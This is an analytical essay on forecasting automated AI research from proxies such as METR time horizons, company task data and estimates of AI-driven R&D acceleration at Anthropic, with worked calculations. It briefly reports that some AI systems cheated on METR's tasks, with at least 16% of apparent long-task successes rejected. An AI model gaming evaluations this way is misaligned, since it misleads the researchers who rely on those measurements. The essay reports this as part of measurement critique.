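Forecasts of AGI are especially hard to check. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and want institutions independent of the AI companies to stress-test the influential models. Until more forecasts resolve, forecasters can at least backtest against smaller AI milestones, such as when a system first completed a certain kind of job.

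### A checklist

A forecaster can widen a date range to account for a rough threshold or an uncertain growth rate, but not for a missing link between the proxy and the milestone. If applications to MATS have no bearing on AGI, changing "2040" to "2025 to 2070" doesn't help, because the middle of that range still comes from the applications. A proxy without this link is uninformative even if it passes the later tests.

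| Test | What to find out | Drop the proxy if | Widen the forecast if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Each causal step, and whether the threshold is necessary or sufficient | Nobody can give a believable path or a stable shared cause | The path is sound but some steps are uncertain. If the threshold is only necessary or only sufficient, give an earliest or latest date |
| Intervention | Who could raise the proxy directly, and whether that would help | People can raise it cheaply without real progress, and have a reason to | People may be inflating it, but independent checks can show by roughly how much |
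| Completeness | What could speed up or delay the milestone while the proxy stays the same | Most progress now comes by routes the proxy leaves out | It leaves out some routes, and their effect can be estimated separately |
| Information | The chance of a crossing if the milestone is near, and if it isn't | The two chances are about equal, and not just because everyone already expects the crossing | The chances differ, but people disagree about how much |
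| Placebo | Whether irrelevant series or thresholds give similar dates | They do, and a good fit or a believable date was the only argument for the proxy | They do, but other evidence supports the link without fixing the threshold |
| Perturbation | How far reasonable changes move the date | They can produce almost any date | They move it further than the stated margin of error |
| Backtest | What the method would have predicted from earlier data | It did no better than the placebos on several past milestones | It did better than the placebos, but its errors were larger than its stated margins |

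## A worked assessment: AI task length as a proxy for automated research

Many forecasts of when AI will take over AI research start from a chart by METR. It plots each leading AI's time horizon, or task length, against its release date, and on a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line. The AI Futures Project relied on this chart before switching to coding uplift. METR publishes its data, and critics have examined it closely, so a forecaster has plenty of evidence for judging this proxy.

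### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January 2026. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than a day. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check.

METR measures the length of a task by paying skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can. It ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. These people have about five years' experience on average, but the projects are new to them. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and says that professionals who know the project would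 probably be faster.

An AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t).

Here p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β determines how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. Suppose an AI has even odds on 16-hour tasks, and each doubling of length halves its odds (which makes β about 0.7). On eight-hour tasks its odds are 2 to 1, a 67% chance, and on four-hour tasks they are 4 to 1, an 80% chance. Its 50% horizon is therefore 16 hours, and its 80% horizon is four hours.

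A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, and AIs usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the 50% horizon: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

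### Why the recent values are uncertain

METR warns that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks. To place an AI on the curve, METR needs enough tasks that the AI fails, and by 2026 the best AIs were completing some of the hardest in the set. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range, or 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers about 15 months of progress.

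The longest tasks are also the worst measured. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the enlarged set and relied on estimates for the rest. Some AIs also cheated, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

The growth rate is easier to estimate than any single value, but it also depends on which tasks are used. For AIs released since 2024, METR found a doubling time of 109 days on its old task set and 89 days on the enlarged one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. Metavert gives the corrected doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

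METR has since built a harder test that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's tasks are now hard enough, but most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so METR does not know very precisely how long the tasks are.

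### How long a horizon would an Automated Coder need?

Any threshold is a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project first required an 80% horizon of three years and later cut this to one year, a difference of only about 1.6 doublings.

The table shows how the date depends on the cutoff. It starts from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of four hours in April 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours, so a horizon of one working year is nine doublings away and a horizon of three working years is 10.6 doublings away.

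| Trend | Doubling time | Reaches one year | Reaches three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | June 2028 | November 2028 |
| METR's November report, from Faisal | 3.6 months | December 2028 | June 2029 |
| METR, since 2023, corrected | 129 days | June 2029 | January 2030 |
| METR, since 2019 | About 7 months | July 2031 | June 2032 |

*Arithmetic from the waiting-time formula. The doubling times are for the 50% horizon, since METR finds that the 80% horizon grows at a very similar rate.*

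Kokotajlo's cut brings the date forward by five to eleven months, while the choice of trend moves it by about three years.

The table is based on the assumption that some finite time horizon is enough, which the AI Futures Project doubts. Engineers can work on a project for as long as it lasts and use what they learned in the first year to make decisions in the fifth. An AI that completed 80% of one-year tasks might still be worse at this. If the job requires an unlimited horizon, none of the dates in the table applies. The required horizon could also be much shorter than a year. If managers can divide a year's work into week-long pieces, an AI with a horizon of a few weeks might replace most engineers.

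### Unrealistic tasks and too few timers

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He starts from differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR itself had listed. A computer scores every task, no task involves working with anyone else, few penalize a single mistake, and the task environment rarely changes unless the AI changes it. METR had also rated its tasks for "messiness", or how much they resembled difficult real work. On the messier half, none of the AIs in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

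He objects even more strongly to the human times. METR's original study used 97 tasks from its largest collection, with 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. METR recruited the engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, so slower workers earned more.

Engineers who succeeded also earned a bonus of half an hour's pay for each hour the task took on average, and the fastest earned a further full hour's pay for each of those hours. On a task averaging four hours at $100 an hour, lingering for an extra hour would earn $100, but losing first place would cost $400. Engineers therefore had good reason to hurry if they thought they could win, and some reason to linger otherwise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR expects the speed bonus to push its times towards a lower bound. Leaving out failed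 attempts also makes the times shorter.

The effect of the error on a milestone's date depends mostly on whether the error changes with task length. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, and the date would move by one doubling time, or about four months. An error confined to the long tasks would also distort the trend. The horizon grew from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Mythos Preview's 16 hours in 37 months, which is 7.9 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If the times for 16-hour tasks were double their true values and those for four-minute tasks were right, there would have been only 6.9 doublings, or one every 5.4 months. METR has the fewest measured times for these long tasks, so Witkin's complaint has become more serious as AIs have improved.

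Witkin also estimated that about a third of the tasks in that collection had public solutions, which AIs might have memorised. METR has since added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and updated 53, but a forecaster should still put more trust in results on unpublished tasks.

METR largely concedes the point about realism. Its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and in a follow-up study AIs did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. The November report adds tasks that need judgement. In one, AIs had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none useful. In another, AIs were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal does report some progress on designing evaluations,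 with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching "borderline above the bar" when every AI had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend to them.

### Human time, the 50% bar and software

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care METR took with its tasks but call the premise flawed. They question whether the time a person needs is a sensible measure of a task's difficulty for an AI. Different tasks are hard for people and AIs, so an AI might easily do a task that takes a person an hour but fail at one that takes ten seconds.

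Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 26 AIs to test whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for AIs. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and estimated how hard each task was for the AIs. Longer tasks were harder on the whole, so human time was a rough measure of difficulty. But difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

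Much of the rise between GPT-4 and o1 took place in that easy stretch, so the chart probably exaggerates progress in 2023 and 2024. Horizons have kept growing on longer tasks, where Nguyen and Fithian found a steadier relation between time and difficulty, but few tasks are long enough to test whether that relation holds beyond a day. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of capability, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, so whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down depends partly on the scale. This doesn't rule out forecasting the Automated Coder, which requires only a scale on which the trend is regular and the threshold is meaningful. It is a bigger problem for interpreting the slope as the speed at which machines are becoming intelligent.

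Marcus and Davis also object to the 50% bar, since an engineer who failed half his assignments would soon lose his job. In the example with a 16-hour horizon at 50%, the same curve gives 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes, 6.6 doublings shorter. If horizons double every four months and the curve keeps its shape, this AI's successors will reach 99% on 16-hour tasks a little over two years later. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Forecasters have to choose a success rate that suits the milestone. For code that another program can check, 80% may be enough, since the AI can try again.

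Their complaint about software matters more for AGI than for the Automated Coder, which is a software milestone. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. Horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

Some critics object mainly to how people read the chart. In Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, Steve Newman complained that people took METR's 2025 study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. He thought readers could learn little about AGI from the study, and that it was some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. METR agrees that people misread it, and warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't do everything an experienced professional does in a working day. But the evidence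 against fast forecasts has weakened. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The working week in Faisal's account is about 40 hours, though on a different set of tasks.

### Real tasks at Google and OpenAI

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam compared these horizons with data from inside AI companies. OpenAI had published its agents' success rates on real research tasks in September and updated them in November. Google DeepMind had included a similar chart, for a single period, when it released Gemini Argon. Naam found that the agents had an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible assignments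 and by faulty tools. He says uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

He needed a benchmark horizon to compare these with, and used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate one. Epoch AI calculates this score by combining many benchmarks, estimating how capable each AI is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. Among the AIs that METR had measured, about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. If one AI has a horizon H and another scores E points more, the second should therefore have a horizon of

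H × 2^(E / 5).

An AI that scores ten ECI points above Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of 16 hours instead of four. Horizons that double every four months correspond to a gain of 15 ECI points a year.

Under this conversion, Naam found that benchmark-based horizons were 41 times as long as Google's real one and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. That puts them at roughly six and nine hours. The conversion is based on AIs up to Mythos Preview, so estimates for stronger AIs are extrapolations. If a doubling really takes six points, the AI ten points ahead has a horizon of less than 13 hours. But even a twofold error would leave most of a 33-fold gap unexplained.

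Part of the gap was expected. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that METR had estimated they take up to ten times as long as an expert. A tenfold difference would account for 3.3 of the five doublings at OpenAI. Naam also acknowledges that the *AI 2027* forecasters set their forecasts on METR's scale knowing that real tasks might give much shorter horizons. If someone chose a one-year threshold partly to allow for this, adding the whole gap to the date would count part of it twice.

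A constant 33-fold gap would delay the milestone by at most five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Slower growth would be much more serious, and Naam argues that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check. Between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. We can treat these as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, and draw METR's curve through the two points for each month.

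| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

*Calculated from OpenAI's success rates, without Naam's adjustments.*

Growth on real tasks is close to METR's trend at 50% success but, as Naam says, much slower at 80%. The rates differ because OpenAI's agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which made the curve of success against task length flatter.

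The 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data because it relies on extending the curve far below the two-hour tasks. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time less than eight months. Naam had monthly data for more task lengths, so his estimate should be better, but his claim about growth covers only four months. Researchers may also have given the agents harder assignments as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

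Faisal reports Naam's estimate that the gap has roughly tripled since June. On METR's trend, benchmark horizons would only have doubled from June to October. A tripled gap would therefore mean real horizons had shrunk, unless benchmark horizons rose faster than that trend or Naam was comparing the data with the steeper curve in *AI 2027*.

The next table gives the year in which the 80% horizon would reach one working year, with and without the gap.

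| 80% horizon in October 2026 | Doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours (benchmark-based) | 2029 | 2031 | 2039 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's real tasks) | 2031 | 2034 | 2047 |

Replacing the benchmark horizon with the real one delays the projected date by less than two years if growth stays fast. Slowing growth to one doubling every 19 months delays it by ten years on the benchmark scale and 16 on the real one. Another year of company data, with the same method and the same kinds of task, would help date the milestone more than a better estimate of the gap between the two horizons.

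### The tests applied

The **mechanism** is reasonably clear for the Automated Coder. An AI that can do longer software tasks without help needs less supervision, and at some point a company no longer needs people to supervise it. A one-year horizon is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for this, so the date an AI reaches it sets no firm limit on the milestone's date in either direction. Automating research also requires judgement, because researchers decide which experiments are worth running and what a confusing result means. METR's curve can't show whether judgement will improve along with coding, because it describes how success falls with task length without explaining why. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the same method to mathematical programming problems, likewise treats the results as summaries of one benchmark. The proxy therefore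 passes for coding, but it passes for a Superhuman AI Researcher only if judgement improves too.

On **intervention**, developers have the means and the motive to raise the horizon. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for correct results, works best where a computer can check the answer, and METR chose its tasks for that property. A company could therefore raise the horizon by training heavily on such problems, while its AI gained little in judgement. The training would probably still produce a better coder, which is progress towards the Automated Coder. METR also reviews suspicious runs for cheating, so a forecaster needn't drop the proxy, though it needs a wider margin and more use of secret tasks.

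**Completeness** is its weakest point. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments. Two AIs with the same horizon could therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to a laboratory.

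The task-length horizon also leaves out cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a person gets more improvement for the money than an AI does. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six AIs spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, two older ones made no real gain, and the expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain and the results come from one contest, but the contest measures research more directly than timed coding tasks do. Task length fails this test as a proxy for automated research unless a forecaster adds separate evidence about judgement and cost.

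The proxy passes weakly on **information**. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028. On METR's latest trend, the 50% horizon should pass a working month of 167 hours in the middle of 2027. If the chance of this is 0.8 when the Automated Coder is near and 0.6 when it isn't, the crossing would raise the forecast only from 30% to 36%. If METR's staff start using evaluations designed by AI by the same date, and the chances of that are 0.7 and 0.2, the forecast would rise from 30% to 60%. All these chances are invented, but it seems right that the second event would move the forecast more, because almost everyone already expects the horizon to keep growing. A large departure from the trend would be more informative if METR could measure it, but with intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, a forecaster might need several new AIs to notice it.

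**Perturbation** gives a mixed result. Using a different set of tasks produces nearly the same date. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a separate benchmark and puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 37.7 hours, three times METR's figure, but with a longer doubling time of 4.8 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about June 2028, compared with September 2028 from METR's estimate and its corrected trend. Using Kokotajlo's threshold moved the date by less than a year. Changing the growth rate moves it much further, from 2028 on METR's fastest trend to 2047 on the slowest reading of OpenAI's data.

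Published margins don't always reflect this. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trends to a working year and recalculates the dates 10,000 times with different selections of AIs, but it warns that the resulting ranges leave out uncertainty about METR's tasks. They also leave out the difference between those tasks and real work. A forecaster who expects real tasks to follow the benchmark trend can defend dating the one-year horizon to between 2028 and about 2034. One who takes Naam's growth rate seriously needs a range that extends into the 2040s.

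## Combining several proxies into one forecast

A forecaster who doubts the task-length date for the Automated Coder can calculate other dates from coding uplift, AI companies' revenue or the share of research that AI does. Averaging several dates seems safer than relying on one, but less so if the proxies are wrong for the same reasons.

### What an average gains

Suppose there are n estimates, each with a typical error of σ, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. If ρ is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1 every estimate misses by the same amount. When we add the estimates up, their separate errors contribute nσ² to the variance of the total, and the pairs contribute n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing the total by n to get the average divides its variance by n², so

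variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If five estimates each have a typical error of 12 months and their errors are independent, their average has a variance of 144/5, or 28.8, and a typical error of about 5 months. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.8, the variance is 144 × 4.2/5, or about 121, and the typical error is 11 months, only one month less than with a single proxy.

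| Number of estimates | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 10.8 |

*Typical error of the average, in months, from the formula.*

Adding still more proxies hardly helps. As n grows, the error approaches σ√ρ, which is 10.7 months at a correlation of 0.8.

An unprecedented milestone has no past errors, so the forecaster has to estimate ρ from what the methods share. If each error is the sum of a common part and a separate part, ρ is the common part's share of the variance. Suppose two of the airline's forecasts use the same battery trend, and a mistake in that trend typically moves both dates by nine months. If each date has a typical total error of 12 months, ρ is 81/144, or 0.56.

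### Choosing the weights

Equal weights make sense when the estimates are about equally good. For two estimates of different quality, the average has the smallest error when the weight on the first is

(σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

If the first proxy's estimate has an error of 12 months and the second's has an error of 24, and the errors are independent, the first estimate gets 80% of the weight. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the first gets all the weight because the second adds no further information. At higher correlations, the weighting formula gives the second estimate a negative weight, which isn't justified when the errors and the correlation are themselves guesses.

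A rougher method is to group the estimates by source and divide the weight among the groups. Suppose four forecasts based on the same survey all give 2028, and a fifth based on separate data gives 2034. A plain average gives early 2029, while weighting the two groups equally gives 2031. The forecaster should set the groups and weights before looking at the dates, so that the dates don't influence the choice.

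Averaging dates can also produce a year that nobody expects. An engineer who thinks battery weight is the only obstacle might forecast 2040, while a lawyer who thinks certification is the only obstacle might forecast 2070. The average is 2055, which is wrong on either theory. When proxies depend on rival linking assumptions, averaging the probabilities they imply for each year works better. Cotra did this with her six anchors and kept 10% of the weight for the possibility that none of them was right.

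### When agreement is evidence

The spread between several dates shows only the parts of their errors that they don't share. If each date has a typical error of σ and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the spread is on average σ√(1 − ρ). For errors of 12 months and a correlation of 0.8, that is 5.4 months, yet the average of five such dates would typically be wrong by 11 months. Close agreement may therefore mean either that every method is accurate or that they all share the same error.

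Agreement between methods is better evidence when they could easily have disagreed. The methods should use different data and, if possible, come from different people who finalized their inputs before seeing one another's results. For each pair of methods, the forecaster can look for any single mistake that would move both dates in the same direction.

### Three methods that agreed in August 2026

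The AI Futures Project's August forecast for the Automated Coder combined time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. It used each proxy to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then used one larger model to estimate when developers will have that much.

In the time-horizon method, the forecaster chooses the time horizon an Automated Coder would need and extrapolates the relation between horizon and effective compute to that horizon. The uplift method starts from the present speed-up and its doubling time, as in the simple calculation that gave May 2028. In the full model, these two figures determine how quickly AIs take over coding tasks as they become more capable, and therefore the capability level at which they can do every coding task.

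For the revenue method, Lifland and colleagues fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster then guesses how much the leading developer would be earning when it first achieved the Automated Coder. If it earned $100 billion a year now and the guess was $1 trillion (both figures are invented), the milestone would be 15 points away, which is one year at the group's assumed pace of 15 points a year.

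Because the method links revenue to capability rather than to the calendar, it can account for slower data-centre construction or for AI that speeds up research. But revenue also depends on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and on the profit it makes from serving them. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. The group expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year as its central range. At sixfold, the invented example takes 15 months instead of 12.

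All three methods gave similar dates, which the group called "a somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and the methods' agreement made him slightly more confident. He also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that they seemed to be moving at about 75% of its speed. That pace pointed to mid-2027, so he moved his forecast one month earlier.

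The agreement has some value because METR's tests, staff surveys and company revenue are quite different data. But all three methods share a forecast of how fast effective compute will grow, and an error in that forecast would shift all three dates in the same direction. The same people also chose the inputs for every method. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs. The agreement is therefore evidence that the three thresholds are consistent with one another, but it provides very little evidence about the growth rate, which was the source of the surprise three months later.

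The three authors disagreed even though they used the same model. Their 10% dates for the Automated Coder are within five months of each other, but their medians differ by up to two years and their 90% dates by up to 40 years. Much of the difference at the late end comes from how much probability each left for the model being wrong. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought that was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He would have got roughly the same figures by giving the model a weight of 86–89% and assigning the rest to a world in which the Automated Coder does not arrive by 2035.

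### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November, the group changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal records of test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to AI models.

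The main measurement that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to the summary that thezvi quotes, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure includes unreleased models. An earlier Anthropic system card gave a figure of about 1.7, and adding the latest internal models raised the estimate.

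That interval doesn't account for uncertainty about how to analyse the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing them gave 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Its overall conclusion of about 2x, with anything from 1.3x to 3x unsurprising, also draws on evidence it could not publish.

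METR then estimated how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It was confident that training computation had not been growing any faster than before. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), these could not explain why it had lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. This fits the 1.7x that the AI Futures Project derived from the report.

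METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he defends them by saying that the causes of the acceleration are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show competitors how to go faster.

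METR's list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, includes possible errors in both directions. The estimate may be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, or to reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low if growth has picked up again recently or if the index understates real-world effects.

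Another calculation seems to support METR's figure. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes from training computation and better algorithms, so if computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raised her estimate to about tenfold, but stressed how uncertain it was.

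Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic employees report. But Redwood Research's rough formula gives about fourfold for a 1.7x acceleration, so the match depends partly on the assumptions. The 12-fold figure is also uncertain because, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and it covers people who were using the company's most capable internal model.

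### Six extrapolations from much the same evidence

The AI Futures Project used METR's report to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive. The SAR goes beyond the Automated Coder because it also has to replace human researchers' judgement.

| Method | SAR date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's pace and AI's share of it |
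| Straight-line growth in "research taste" | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | The recent pace, plus staff self-reports for the later date |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's figures on its own research tasks |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | An assumed feedback loop |
| Exponential growth in labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff self-reports |

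*Dates from Lifland and colleagues.*

The group got its earliest date by running its model with many combinations of inputs and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. Few runs met this condition, so the date depends on combinations of inputs that the group had thought unlikely. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates became later because the remaining runs were accelerating less steeply.

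Research taste is the ability to choose experiments worth running. The method that extrapolates it is a simplified version of the same model and assumes progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further. This method has some support from outside Anthropic. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that, after seeing early results from a test by P-Zero Research, Lifland had raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves.

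The first three methods all depend on the recent acceleration, for which METR's study is the main evidence. The last method and the later of the two dates in the third row both depend on what Anthropic's employees say about themselves. Anthropic also supplied the automation figures. The date from Davidson's model assumes that AI can keep improving its own software fast enough to set off an explosion in capability, so the model can't be evidence that this will happen.

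These sources also overlap. METR counted interviews and surveys of Anthropic's staff among its evidence, so exaggerated self-reports could have affected both METR's judgement of the pace and the forecasts that use those reports directly. If the six dates had equal errors and a correlation of 0.8, together they would provide no more information than 1.2 independent estimates. Yet readers can easily take them as confirming one another. In a comment that thezvi quotes, the researcher Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures, found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027, and noted that this agreed with other methods.

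Self-reports deserve a small weight in any case. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd himself doubted the absolute size of the gains that Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2026. In METR's survey of the value of people's work, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in value at only 1.4x to 2x.

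Evidence from other organisations is more mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted unseen data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But Epoch AI published this in April, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, rather than to AI doing research. When Naam required 80% success, his data on real tasks at OpenAI also showed slower growth than the benchmarks.

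### Another explanation for the acceleration

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may simply have reached an old milestone late. The best score on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The scores of Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. If AI's help with research had caused a further acceleration, the blogger would have expected the leading score to speed up a second time, to about four times its original rate.

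Increased spending could explain another part of the change. METR excluded faster growth in training computation, but a company can also buy more data, more staff and more computation for experiments. METR looked at some of these inputs and said that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

According to 80,000 Hours, METR replies that explanations of this sort don't account for why the acceleration lasted. That reply seems weak against nostalgebraist's explanation, because OpenAI's faster trend also lasted and stayed roughly straight after the break. METR may have a better answer in the redacted evidence. Without seeing that evidence, an outsider can't tell whether AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration or a much smaller share.

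The February 2027 date in the table depends on the answer, because the group selected runs by how much AI was contributing. The research-taste method gives a date in 2027 whatever caused the faster pace, but it assumes that the pace will continue and that higher scores on checkable tasks bring better judgement about experiments.

### One probability, with its conditions

The following example combines this evidence into the chance of a SAR by the end of 2027. The weights and probabilities are invented.

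| Evidence | Weight | Chance by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate and extrapolations from it | 40% | 70% |
| Staff self-reports and Anthropic's automation figures | 15% | 45% |
| Evidence from outside Anthropic | 30% | 15% |
| None of these methods works | 15% | 5% |

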